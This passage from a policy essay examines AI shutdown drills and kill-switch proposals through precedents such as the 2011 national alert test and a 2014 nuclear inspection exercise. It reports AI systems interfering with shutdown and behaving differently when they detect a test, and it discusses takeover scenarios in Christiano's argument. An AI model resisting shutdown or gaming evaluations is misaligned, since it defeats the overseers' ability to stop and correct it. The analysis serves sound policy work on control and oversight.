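The exchange's original proposal did not require the exchange itself to take part in tests. The exchange added that duty after the SEC asked for comments on the omission. The AI Kill Switch Act lacks a testing requirement, and these three duties would be a sensible model for one.

### Sending an alert to the whole country

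The Emergency Alert System exists mainly so that the US president can speak live to the whole population in a catastrophe. As of 2013, no president had used it for this. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sends a special code over a telephone link to a few dozen radio stations, which broadcast it. Other stations pick up the message and rebroadcast it to still more stations. The president's voice should be on every station within about 40 seconds.

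For years officials had tested the US Emergency Alert System in pieces. Stations ran weekly and monthly tests within their own state or area, FEMA checked its link to the first group of stations, and the weather service and state officials tested their own equipment. Stations also carried thousands of real warnings a year about storms and missing children. FEMA tried the presidential code in Alaska in January 2010 and January 2011, but nobody sent it through the whole national system until 2 p.m. on 9 November 2011.

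The results are in the FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013), a report by the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator.

| Who reported | Reports | Did not receive the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and television broadcasters | 13,787 | 17% |
| Cable systems (counted by local facility) | 2,944 | 27% |
| All | 16,731 | 18% |

Some stations received the alert but could not pass it on, so more than 18% failed to deliver it to the public. The figures also leave out stations that did not file the compulsory report. A significant number still had not filed more than a year later, and some of them plausibly had something to hide.

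The failure rate varied by state. Texas broadcasters reported informally that only 22 of their 1,252 stations, less than 2%, had missed the alert. In Oregon, most stations could not broadcast the complete message. Portland had no direct link to FEMA and depended on a station that received the alert by satellite from National Public Radio. That station's equipment cut the alert off partway through, so the stations listening to it missed the rest. A drill held only in Texas would have given a very misleading picture of the country.

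#### Why the earlier tests missed the faults

The routine tests and warnings used recorded messages, which stations could choose whether to broadcast. A presidential alert has a different code and opens a live audio channel, so thousands of successful storm warnings were weak evidence that it would work. Some faults also could not be seen from any single station. For example, FEMA's end of the system accidentally sent the opening tones twice, which garbled the sound for many stations further down the relay chain.

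Other faults arose because manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently. The test alert carried a location code for Washington, D.C., because there was no national code. Some equipment ignored the code and broadcast the alert, while other equipment rejected it as meant for somewhere else. The alert's time stamp was also three minutes fast. One manufacturer's machines waited until 2:03 p.m. to broadcast it, because its engineers thought the rules required this, while other makes broadcast it immediately. Each machine could have passed its own manufacturer's tests. A halt order that several cloud companies' software had to interpret could fail in the same way.

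FEMA tested with the live code, which took about two years of planning and a large publicity campaign to prevent panic. A milder code intended for national tests would have avoided much of this trouble, but under the rules then in force, equipment did not treat it like the live code, so a success would have proved little. FEMA later recommended that the FCC consider changing its rules so that the milder code could replace the live one in tests. Organisers of AI drills face the same choice when they decide whether to mark an order as a test. If the recipients' staff or software treat marked orders differently, the drill will miss faults in how they handle real ones.

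It is not clear whether a real alert would have done better or worse. The test itself caused some failures, because it lasted only 30 seconds and one company's equipment could not rebroadcast anything shorter than 75 seconds. But everyone knew the date in advance and the electricity was on, and neither might be true in a catastrophe. The FCC called the system "basically sound", which seems fair for its design, but the test found thousands of stations that would have been silent. FEMA and the affected stations could then start repairing faults that had remained through years of component tests.

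### Rehearsing an inspection that no state could yet request

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. Once it is in force, member states will be able to request an inspection of a site where they suspect an explosion took place. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, has practised these inspections for years but cannot yet carry out a real one.

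Its second full-scale exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 near the Dead Sea in Jordan. In the scenario, other states had accused a fictional country called Maridia of a secret nuclear test. Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* reports that 40 inspectors began with flights over the area, satellite images and seismic sensors. They then used more intrusive methods, such as mapping the ground's magnetic field, and narrowed the search until they found traces of radioactive material in one small area. They used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows, some for the first time.

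More than 200 experts took part in the CTBTO's 2014 field exercise. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* gives an estimated cost of $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. Idling five million AI chips for an hour would cost about the same, at $2 a chip. Preparation took four years and included smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary, according to the CTBTO's *High-level group observes IFE14’s field activities* (2014).

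John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, gave a preliminary verdict in the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and improved on both the first full-scale exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008, and the smaller ones. His qualification matters because there was no real inspection to compare the exercise with, so this case can't show whether rehearsal predicts performance. At most, it shows that the inspectors' technical skill improved from one rehearsal to the next.

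The exercise was probably least realistic about what would matter most in a dispute. Jordan had offered to host it and Jordan's king was its patron, so the inspectors could count on being let in. The experts playing Maridia's officials could argue over access, but they had no bomb programme to protect and no army to turn the inspectors away. The organisers had also written the scenario, whereas real inspectors might search for weeks without knowing whether there was anything to find.

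Even so, the 2014 exercise is the most useful of the four cases for anyone drafting a dormant agreement on AI. Governments that had not brought the treaty into force still paid to train its inspectors and find out which techniques worked. They could do the same for AI by having inspectors look for a hidden training run in a willing country. The organisers could leave some of the candidate sites idle to test whether the inspectors make false accusations.

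### Which conditions a halt of AI would share

The table compares the cases with two kinds of AI halt. The AI entries are judgements based on the halts of 2026 and on proposed laws and treaties.

| Case | Single authority? | Willing participants? | Short stop? | Restart agreed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Shield | One in each country, with joint planning | Yes | Yes, 12 hours at most | Yes, at a fixed minute |
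| Ground stop of 11 September 2001 | Yes, within the US | Yes, apart from the hijackers | No, days | No |
| Share-trading halts of March 2020 | Common rules for all stock exchanges; futures separate | Yes | Yes, 15 minutes | Yes |
| 2011 alert test | Yes | Mostly; the law required it | Nothing stopped | Not needed |
| 2014 inspection exercise | Yes, the CTBTO | Yes | Nothing stopped | Not needed |
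| Emergency shutdown of one American developer's model | Possibly | Perhaps | Perhaps; 18 days in June 2026 | Not in June 2026, but possible |
| Worldwide AI moratorium | No | Not all | No, years | Not yet |

An emergency shutdown at one American company could have most of the conditions that helped Sky Shield and the trading halts, but a worldwide moratorium would start with none of them. Good results from the older cases are therefore moderately encouraging for an emergency shutdown but provide almost no evidence about a moratorium.

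Companies' willingness to take part depended heavily on the stop being short and applying to competitors too. Nine airlines put their combined losses from the 1960 exercise at about half a million dollars. Their trade association promised to cooperate again, asking mainly for 90 days' notice and for the exercise to be held on a holiday weekend. Foreign airlines stayed on the ground as well, so no airline lost passengers to a rival that was still flying. Stock exchanges likewise have little to fear from a 15-minute halt that closes all of them at once. An AI developer that stopped for a year while a foreign competitor kept training would be in a much worse position, and none of the rehearsals described here tested whether participants would stop under those conditions.

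The trading halts also suggest that divided authority would delay a shutdown. The stock exchanges shared one set of rules and one stream of messages, and they stopped together. Futures, which traded on a different exchange under a different regulator, continued trading for another minute. The gap would be wider for an AI halt across two countries, unless their governments had agreed on the wording of the order and tested a common way of sending it.

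An agreed restart is the easiest condition to meet, because it only has to be written into the order. The last line of the 1961 flight ban specified when it would end, which avoided the kind of negotiation that followed the order against Fable 5. An order for a drill or a short precautionary halt of AI could also specify an end, with a new signature needed for any extension. In a real emergency, a fixed end could be dangerous, since a model might be restarted before anyone had found the fault. In that case, the order should state what an inspector must confirm before the restart, and who decides if the inspector cannot confirm it.

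## What shutdown drills miss

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, backed by penalties. It compares these "fire drills" to the test messages that operators still send every hour on the hotline between Moscow and Washington. The services would be off for ten minutes a year, or about 0.002% of the time.

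If every company took part and the first four drills succeeded, the results would be much better evidence than anyone has today that halt orders arrive and that services stop together. But the participants, like the airlines in Sky Shield, would know exactly when they could start again. The drills could also miss failures that have little to do with whether the equipment works.

### Willingness to bear the cost

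A five-minute stop costs a company too little to show whether it would accept a long one, and the same is true of a test order to suspend a dummy account. A company that earns $40 billion a year from AI takes in about $380,000 in five minutes and $3.3 billion in 30 days. A month's halt might also put its loans and share price at risk.

Public support is similarly untested. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, and some might change their minds after a week without a service they used every day.

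Requests for exemptions from a drill are a useful warning sign. If five of eight companies ask to keep serving their largest customers during a five-minute drill, they would probably push much harder for exemptions in a real halt.

Organisers could test willingness further by not telling companies when the drill will end. Companies would agree to stop for between one hour and three days, with the length set by a sealed random draw. Observers would record when each company first asked to resume and which officials it called. If most companies had called a minister by the sixth hour, a halt of several weeks would need a minister who could resist strong pressure to end it.

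People who favour drills can reply that the will to halt AI depends partly on the capacity to do so, since few ministers would order a halt they expected to fail. They can also argue that only a few people need persuading. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed that fewer than ten people could slow AI if they agreed to, including the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China.

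If Irving is right, an interviewer could ask each of them privately, "If the others were bound to stop, would you?" But he also complained that the lab heads were interested only in steps they would not have to take alone. And each of these people answers to others, such as a board or an electorate, so an agreement they made in the first week might not last until the tenth.

### Dependence on AI

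A five-minute shutdown drill can miss an organisation's dependence on AI, because most people can do without it for that long. If a hospital's scheduling tool stops, the clerk can wait until it returns, and the drill's results will show no harm. If staff wait instead of doing the work another way, that suggests the organisation has no working substitute.

Delays add up in a longer halt. Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day and its staff can process only 800 without AI. After an hour they are about 25 claims behind, which they can clear the same afternoon. After 30 working days they are 6,000 behind.

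AI is also spreading to services that matter much more than insurance claims. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that it is becoming essential to the US electricity grid, transport and communications, and that AI needs power and telecommunications to run. A long halt could therefore disrupt some of the systems that officials need to manage the halt. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course, and they think the remedies will become prohibitively expensive if governments wait.

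Lost skills would be hard to detect in a short drill. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) reports that at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, US states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running, because few younger ones knew the old programming language COBOL. It also describes nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of some weapons materials but could not reproduce a component from the 1970s and 1980s. A five-minute drill could go equally well in 2027, when experienced staff still remember how to work without AI, and in 2037, after they have retired.

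How much a halt shuts down matters as well as how long it lasts. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. Disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre, so they want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. A harmless drill on one model is therefore poor evidence of how much harm stopping all models would cause.

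A proposal for "safe fallback" aims to reduce that harm. Regulators would require AI providers to prepare, for each important use, a quick switch to either a weaker, more trustworthy model or a method without AI. The precedent is the rule that hospitals must have backup power. In the proposal's main example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are planning an attack together. OpenAI notifies the company and immediately redirects its requests to GPT-4, rewording them to suit the older model. The company puts human security experts on call until GPT-5 is safe to use again. OpenAI and the company would have tested these steps beforehand.

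The proposal leaves open what the fallback should be in most cases, and the right choice depends on how much the halt covers.

| Fallback | When it would help | Why it might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same developer | One model is faulty | The older model has the same fault, or there are too few chips to run it for everyone |
| A rival's model | One developer has to stop | The halt covers the rival too |
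| Ordinary software | All frontier AI has to stop | Nobody has maintained it since the AI took over |
| Trained staff | All AI has to stop | They have left or are out of practice |

A company that uses a rival developer's model as its backup would pass every drill that stopped one developer at a time, but would fail if both developers were halted at once.

A hospital department could properly test its dependence on AI by working from its fallback for a whole month, with the usual model on standby in case a patient would otherwise come to harm. The hospital would count how often staff had to use the model. If the count rose from year to year, a long halt would be getting harder to bear. RAND recommends human-led fallback procedures for every automated critical system and a reserve of workers who take part in drills and regularly renew their qualifications.

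Regular drills may prompt customers to keep a substitute ready, which is an advantage of ControlAI's proposal. But a substitute that is adequate for five minutes may be far too slow to rely on for a month.

### Rivals, other countries and downloaded models

Five minutes is also far too short to reveal displacement. Helen Toner, who runs CSET, expects emergency shutdowns to help "to some extent, but not completely". According to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, one of her reasons is that people can run AI on computers outside US jurisdiction. The British government objected to a national switch on similar grounds, and the bluntest version of that objection is Hale's (2026) headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

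Models that anyone can download are especially difficult to halt, because the developer usually doesn't know who has a copy. Removing the file from the original website only stops new downloads from that site. If 10,000 people have the file and 99.9% of them delete it on request, any of the ten who still have it can publish it again.

The weights are useless without hardware, however. Serving a large model to millions of people takes thousands of chips, so governments could still prevent its use on that scale by acting against data centres and cloud companies. They would have much less chance of stopping a small model running on a laptop.

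If an AI system were running copies of itself in many countries, officials might have only last resorts left. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. All three have serious limits and would cause collateral damage, and governments could not responsibly rehearse the first two live.

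After a longer drill, outsiders could look for displacement by checking whether downloads of open-weight models or the price of renting chips abroad had risen. Researchers could also test a recall by publishing a harmless model, waiting three months, asking everyone to delete it, and counting the copies they could still find. The result would probably overstate how well a real recall would work, because nobody has a reason to hide a useless file.

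Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably reply that a halt to new training does not require recalling old models. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would leave them running. But this reply gets weaker as developers release more capable models for download, because no halt can reliably reduce AI capabilities below those of the best model people have already downloaded.

### Results that go out of date

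Suppose a halt depends on 50 people, programs and contracts, and 3% of them change each month. By the next drill, six months later, about eight of the 50 will be new, and the last drill won't have tested them. A deliberate improvement can also make an old result irrelevant. According to Axios, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If these replace the staff who now decide whether to pause an agent, OpenAI's earlier drills will be evidence about a procedure it no longer uses. The new procedure could also have its own faults, such as stopping harmless work.

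A simple check is to compare the date of the last drill with the dates of the company's newest model, data centre and cloud contract. It would make sense to require a new test after any major change instead of waiting for the next scheduled drill. California's governor has asked for something close to this. His September order calls for recommendations under which independent testers would keep verifying shutdown mechanisms, Financial Express reports.

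ControlAI's supporters could fairly argue that drills should be more frequent because their results go out of date. The hotline is a useful model because a test message costs almost nothing. Governments could send one to every AI company each hour and run the expensive shutdowns only twice a year. The messages would detect a broken connection within an hour, but not a new data centre missing from the shutdown plan.

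### Systems that behave differently in earnest

In controlled studies, some AI systems have interfered with shutdown. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can also notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

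Homeland Security Newswire advises organisations to give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. Drills alone can't make them sure if an agent can tell when it is in a drill. Testers can compare how the agent behaves in drills that resemble ordinary work and in drills that are obviously tests, but finding no difference may only mean that the agent recognised both as drills.

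A better answer from defenders of drills is to test controls that work without the agent's cooperation. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that emergency controls may have to restrict an agent's network access and cut its links to the machines running its model. The article also warns that a stopped agent may already have sent instructions, such as a payment order, that other systems will carry out. Observers should therefore check those systems too.

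### False assurance

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that companies would do only what a kill-switch law required instead of competing to be safer. He told Reason that the law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*).

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control disasters that organisations have little idea how to control, such as a nuclear war or a huge oil spill. These plans reassure the public and make the organisation look competent, whether or not anyone could carry them out. Planners often make them seem plausible by comparing the disaster with something familiar, for example by treating the flight from a nuclear attack like an ordinary evacuation. A government would be making the same kind of comparison if it cited a five-minute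 interruption as proof that it could enforce a five-year moratorium.

Organisers can easily measure false assurance. Before and after a drill at American companies, they could ask officials how likely it is that a Chinese developer would obey a halt. The drill provides no evidence about this, so if the average answer rises from 30% to 50%, the drill has falsely reassured them. Another bad sign would be a long series of drills that never led anyone to change anything.

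Clarke's criticism applies more strongly to paper plans than to live drills, because a drill can fail in public, as the 2011 alert test did at thousands of stations. A drill becomes a fantasy document only if its organisers make it so easy that it cannot fail.

Thierer's criticism is harder to dismiss, since companies often aim for the legal minimum. But no law required a kill switch in the summer of 2026, and competition did not prevent the break-ins. A regulator could preserve some competition by publishing each company's measured results instead of just whether it passed. If one company took 8 minutes to stop its models and another took 50, both would meet a one-hour limit, but customers and insurers could see the difference.

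### Hijacking and political abuse

Most drills test whether a proper shutdown order works, but not whether an improper one would fail. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a mandatory switch could add new weaknesses to digital infrastructure, and compares it to the Clipper Chip. According to Reason, similar concerns helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which critics feared would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

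A legitimate official could also abuse the switch. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order against Anthropic showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. An order that gives no reasons, or a run of orders against companies that have criticised the government, would be a sign of abuse.

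Organisers could include a few unlawful orders in a drill. One might carry a genuine signature but tell the company to cut off service to a newspaper or an opposition party. The company's lawyers should refuse it. A company that obeys every order has a serious fault, even if its shutdowns are fast.

Safeguards against abuse do not always make a halt less reliable. Suppose officials can each be reached in time on 95% of occasions, independently of one another:

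- if one official must approve the halt, approval is possible 95% of the time;
- if three particular officials must all approve, it is possible about 86% of the time;
- if any three of five officials must approve, it is possible about 99.9% of the time.

The three-of-five rule is the most reliable rule, and it prevents one corrupt or impersonated official from acting alone. It works less well if one network failure cuts off all five officials or if they disagree.

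Supporters of a statutory switch can point out that the June order was issued without one. The power to stop a leading model already exists, so a law that defined the trigger, required reasons and allowed appeals could make abuse less likely. This argument is persuasive for a switch limited to emergencies at American companies, but less persuasive for a worldwide system of chip controls, which would give its operators a power that no government has now.

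### Christiano's argument

President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop" AI systems, according to Axios. Christiano argued in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that stopping them is harder than it sounds. He thinks there is a high risk that AI will take over within three years, meaning that people who wanted to stop it would be unable to. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In the lectures, which he published with Wiblin, he concedes that any such number is subjective because there are no comparable events to count.

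His case against relying on a later shutdown has five parts:

1. AI that helps to develop its successors could improve very quickly, going from moderate effects on the world to superhuman ability within months.
2. Companies and governments may not assess risks well enough to notice in time that something is going wrong.
3. A shutdown would need many people's support. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his concern that this would be hard to secure even before AI began to disrupt it. An AI system could recruit human allies, set groups against one another and confuse the public about whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing its power.
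4. Anyone who stopped using AI would be at a disadvantage against people who kept using it.
5. Somebody might steal the model's weights, or the methods for building it, while its developer waited. The developer would then be racing a rival with an equally capable system.

Christiano concludes that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should probably slow down now, by not training larger and smarter models, until they have the means to slow down later.

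Much of this depends on how capable AI becomes. The 2026 halts involved systems that their developers could still stop, so they are poor evidence about superhuman ones. According to Christiano and Wiblin's summary, the Hugging Face attack developed much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) says a crux is whether a similar incident with a much stronger model would be hard to recover from, and suspects that many people don't believe it would. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly has less reason to accept Christiano's conclusion.

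Suppose, using invented figures, that AI takes four months to go from the first clear warning to a level at which nobody could stop it, and governments need six months to agree on a halt and carry it out. The halt would come two months too late. If developers had already halved their pace, governments would have eight months, which is enough. Rehearsals that cut the governments' time from six months to three would also be enough, even if developers kept going at full speed. Exercises can give some idea of how long governments need, but nobody can measure beforehand how long AI will take to reach that level.

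Slowing down now requires rival companies and governments to agree to it, and Christiano himself doubts that they could easily do so later. He could reply that agreement is easier while no AI system can seriously disrupt it. That seems right, but the companies and governments still disagree now.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu calls the 2026 incidents "warning shots" and treats them as a reason to build a kill switch. That reason holds even if Christiano is right, because a switch that worked only on moderately capable systems could still stop attacks like those of 2026. The harm would come from trusting it against stronger systems. His argument does affect what to build and test first. Better security for model weights would make theft less likely during a halt, and independent specialists can test it by trying to steal a dummy file. Governments could also rehearse telling the public about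 a shutdown, for example by showing volunteers one genuine announcement and several convincing forgeries and counting how many follow the genuine one.

Arrangements that stop AI by default have an advantage when people are confused or disagree, because the AI stops unless several people renew its permission every week, instead of running until someone orders a halt. Chips with built-in licences would work this way, but they are unlikely to be widespread before 2031, well after the three years that worry Christiano most. Until then, a developer could set its largest training runs to end each Friday unless three named people, one of them outside the company, agreed to continue. An auditor could test the arrangement by asking one of the three, without warning, to withhold approval.
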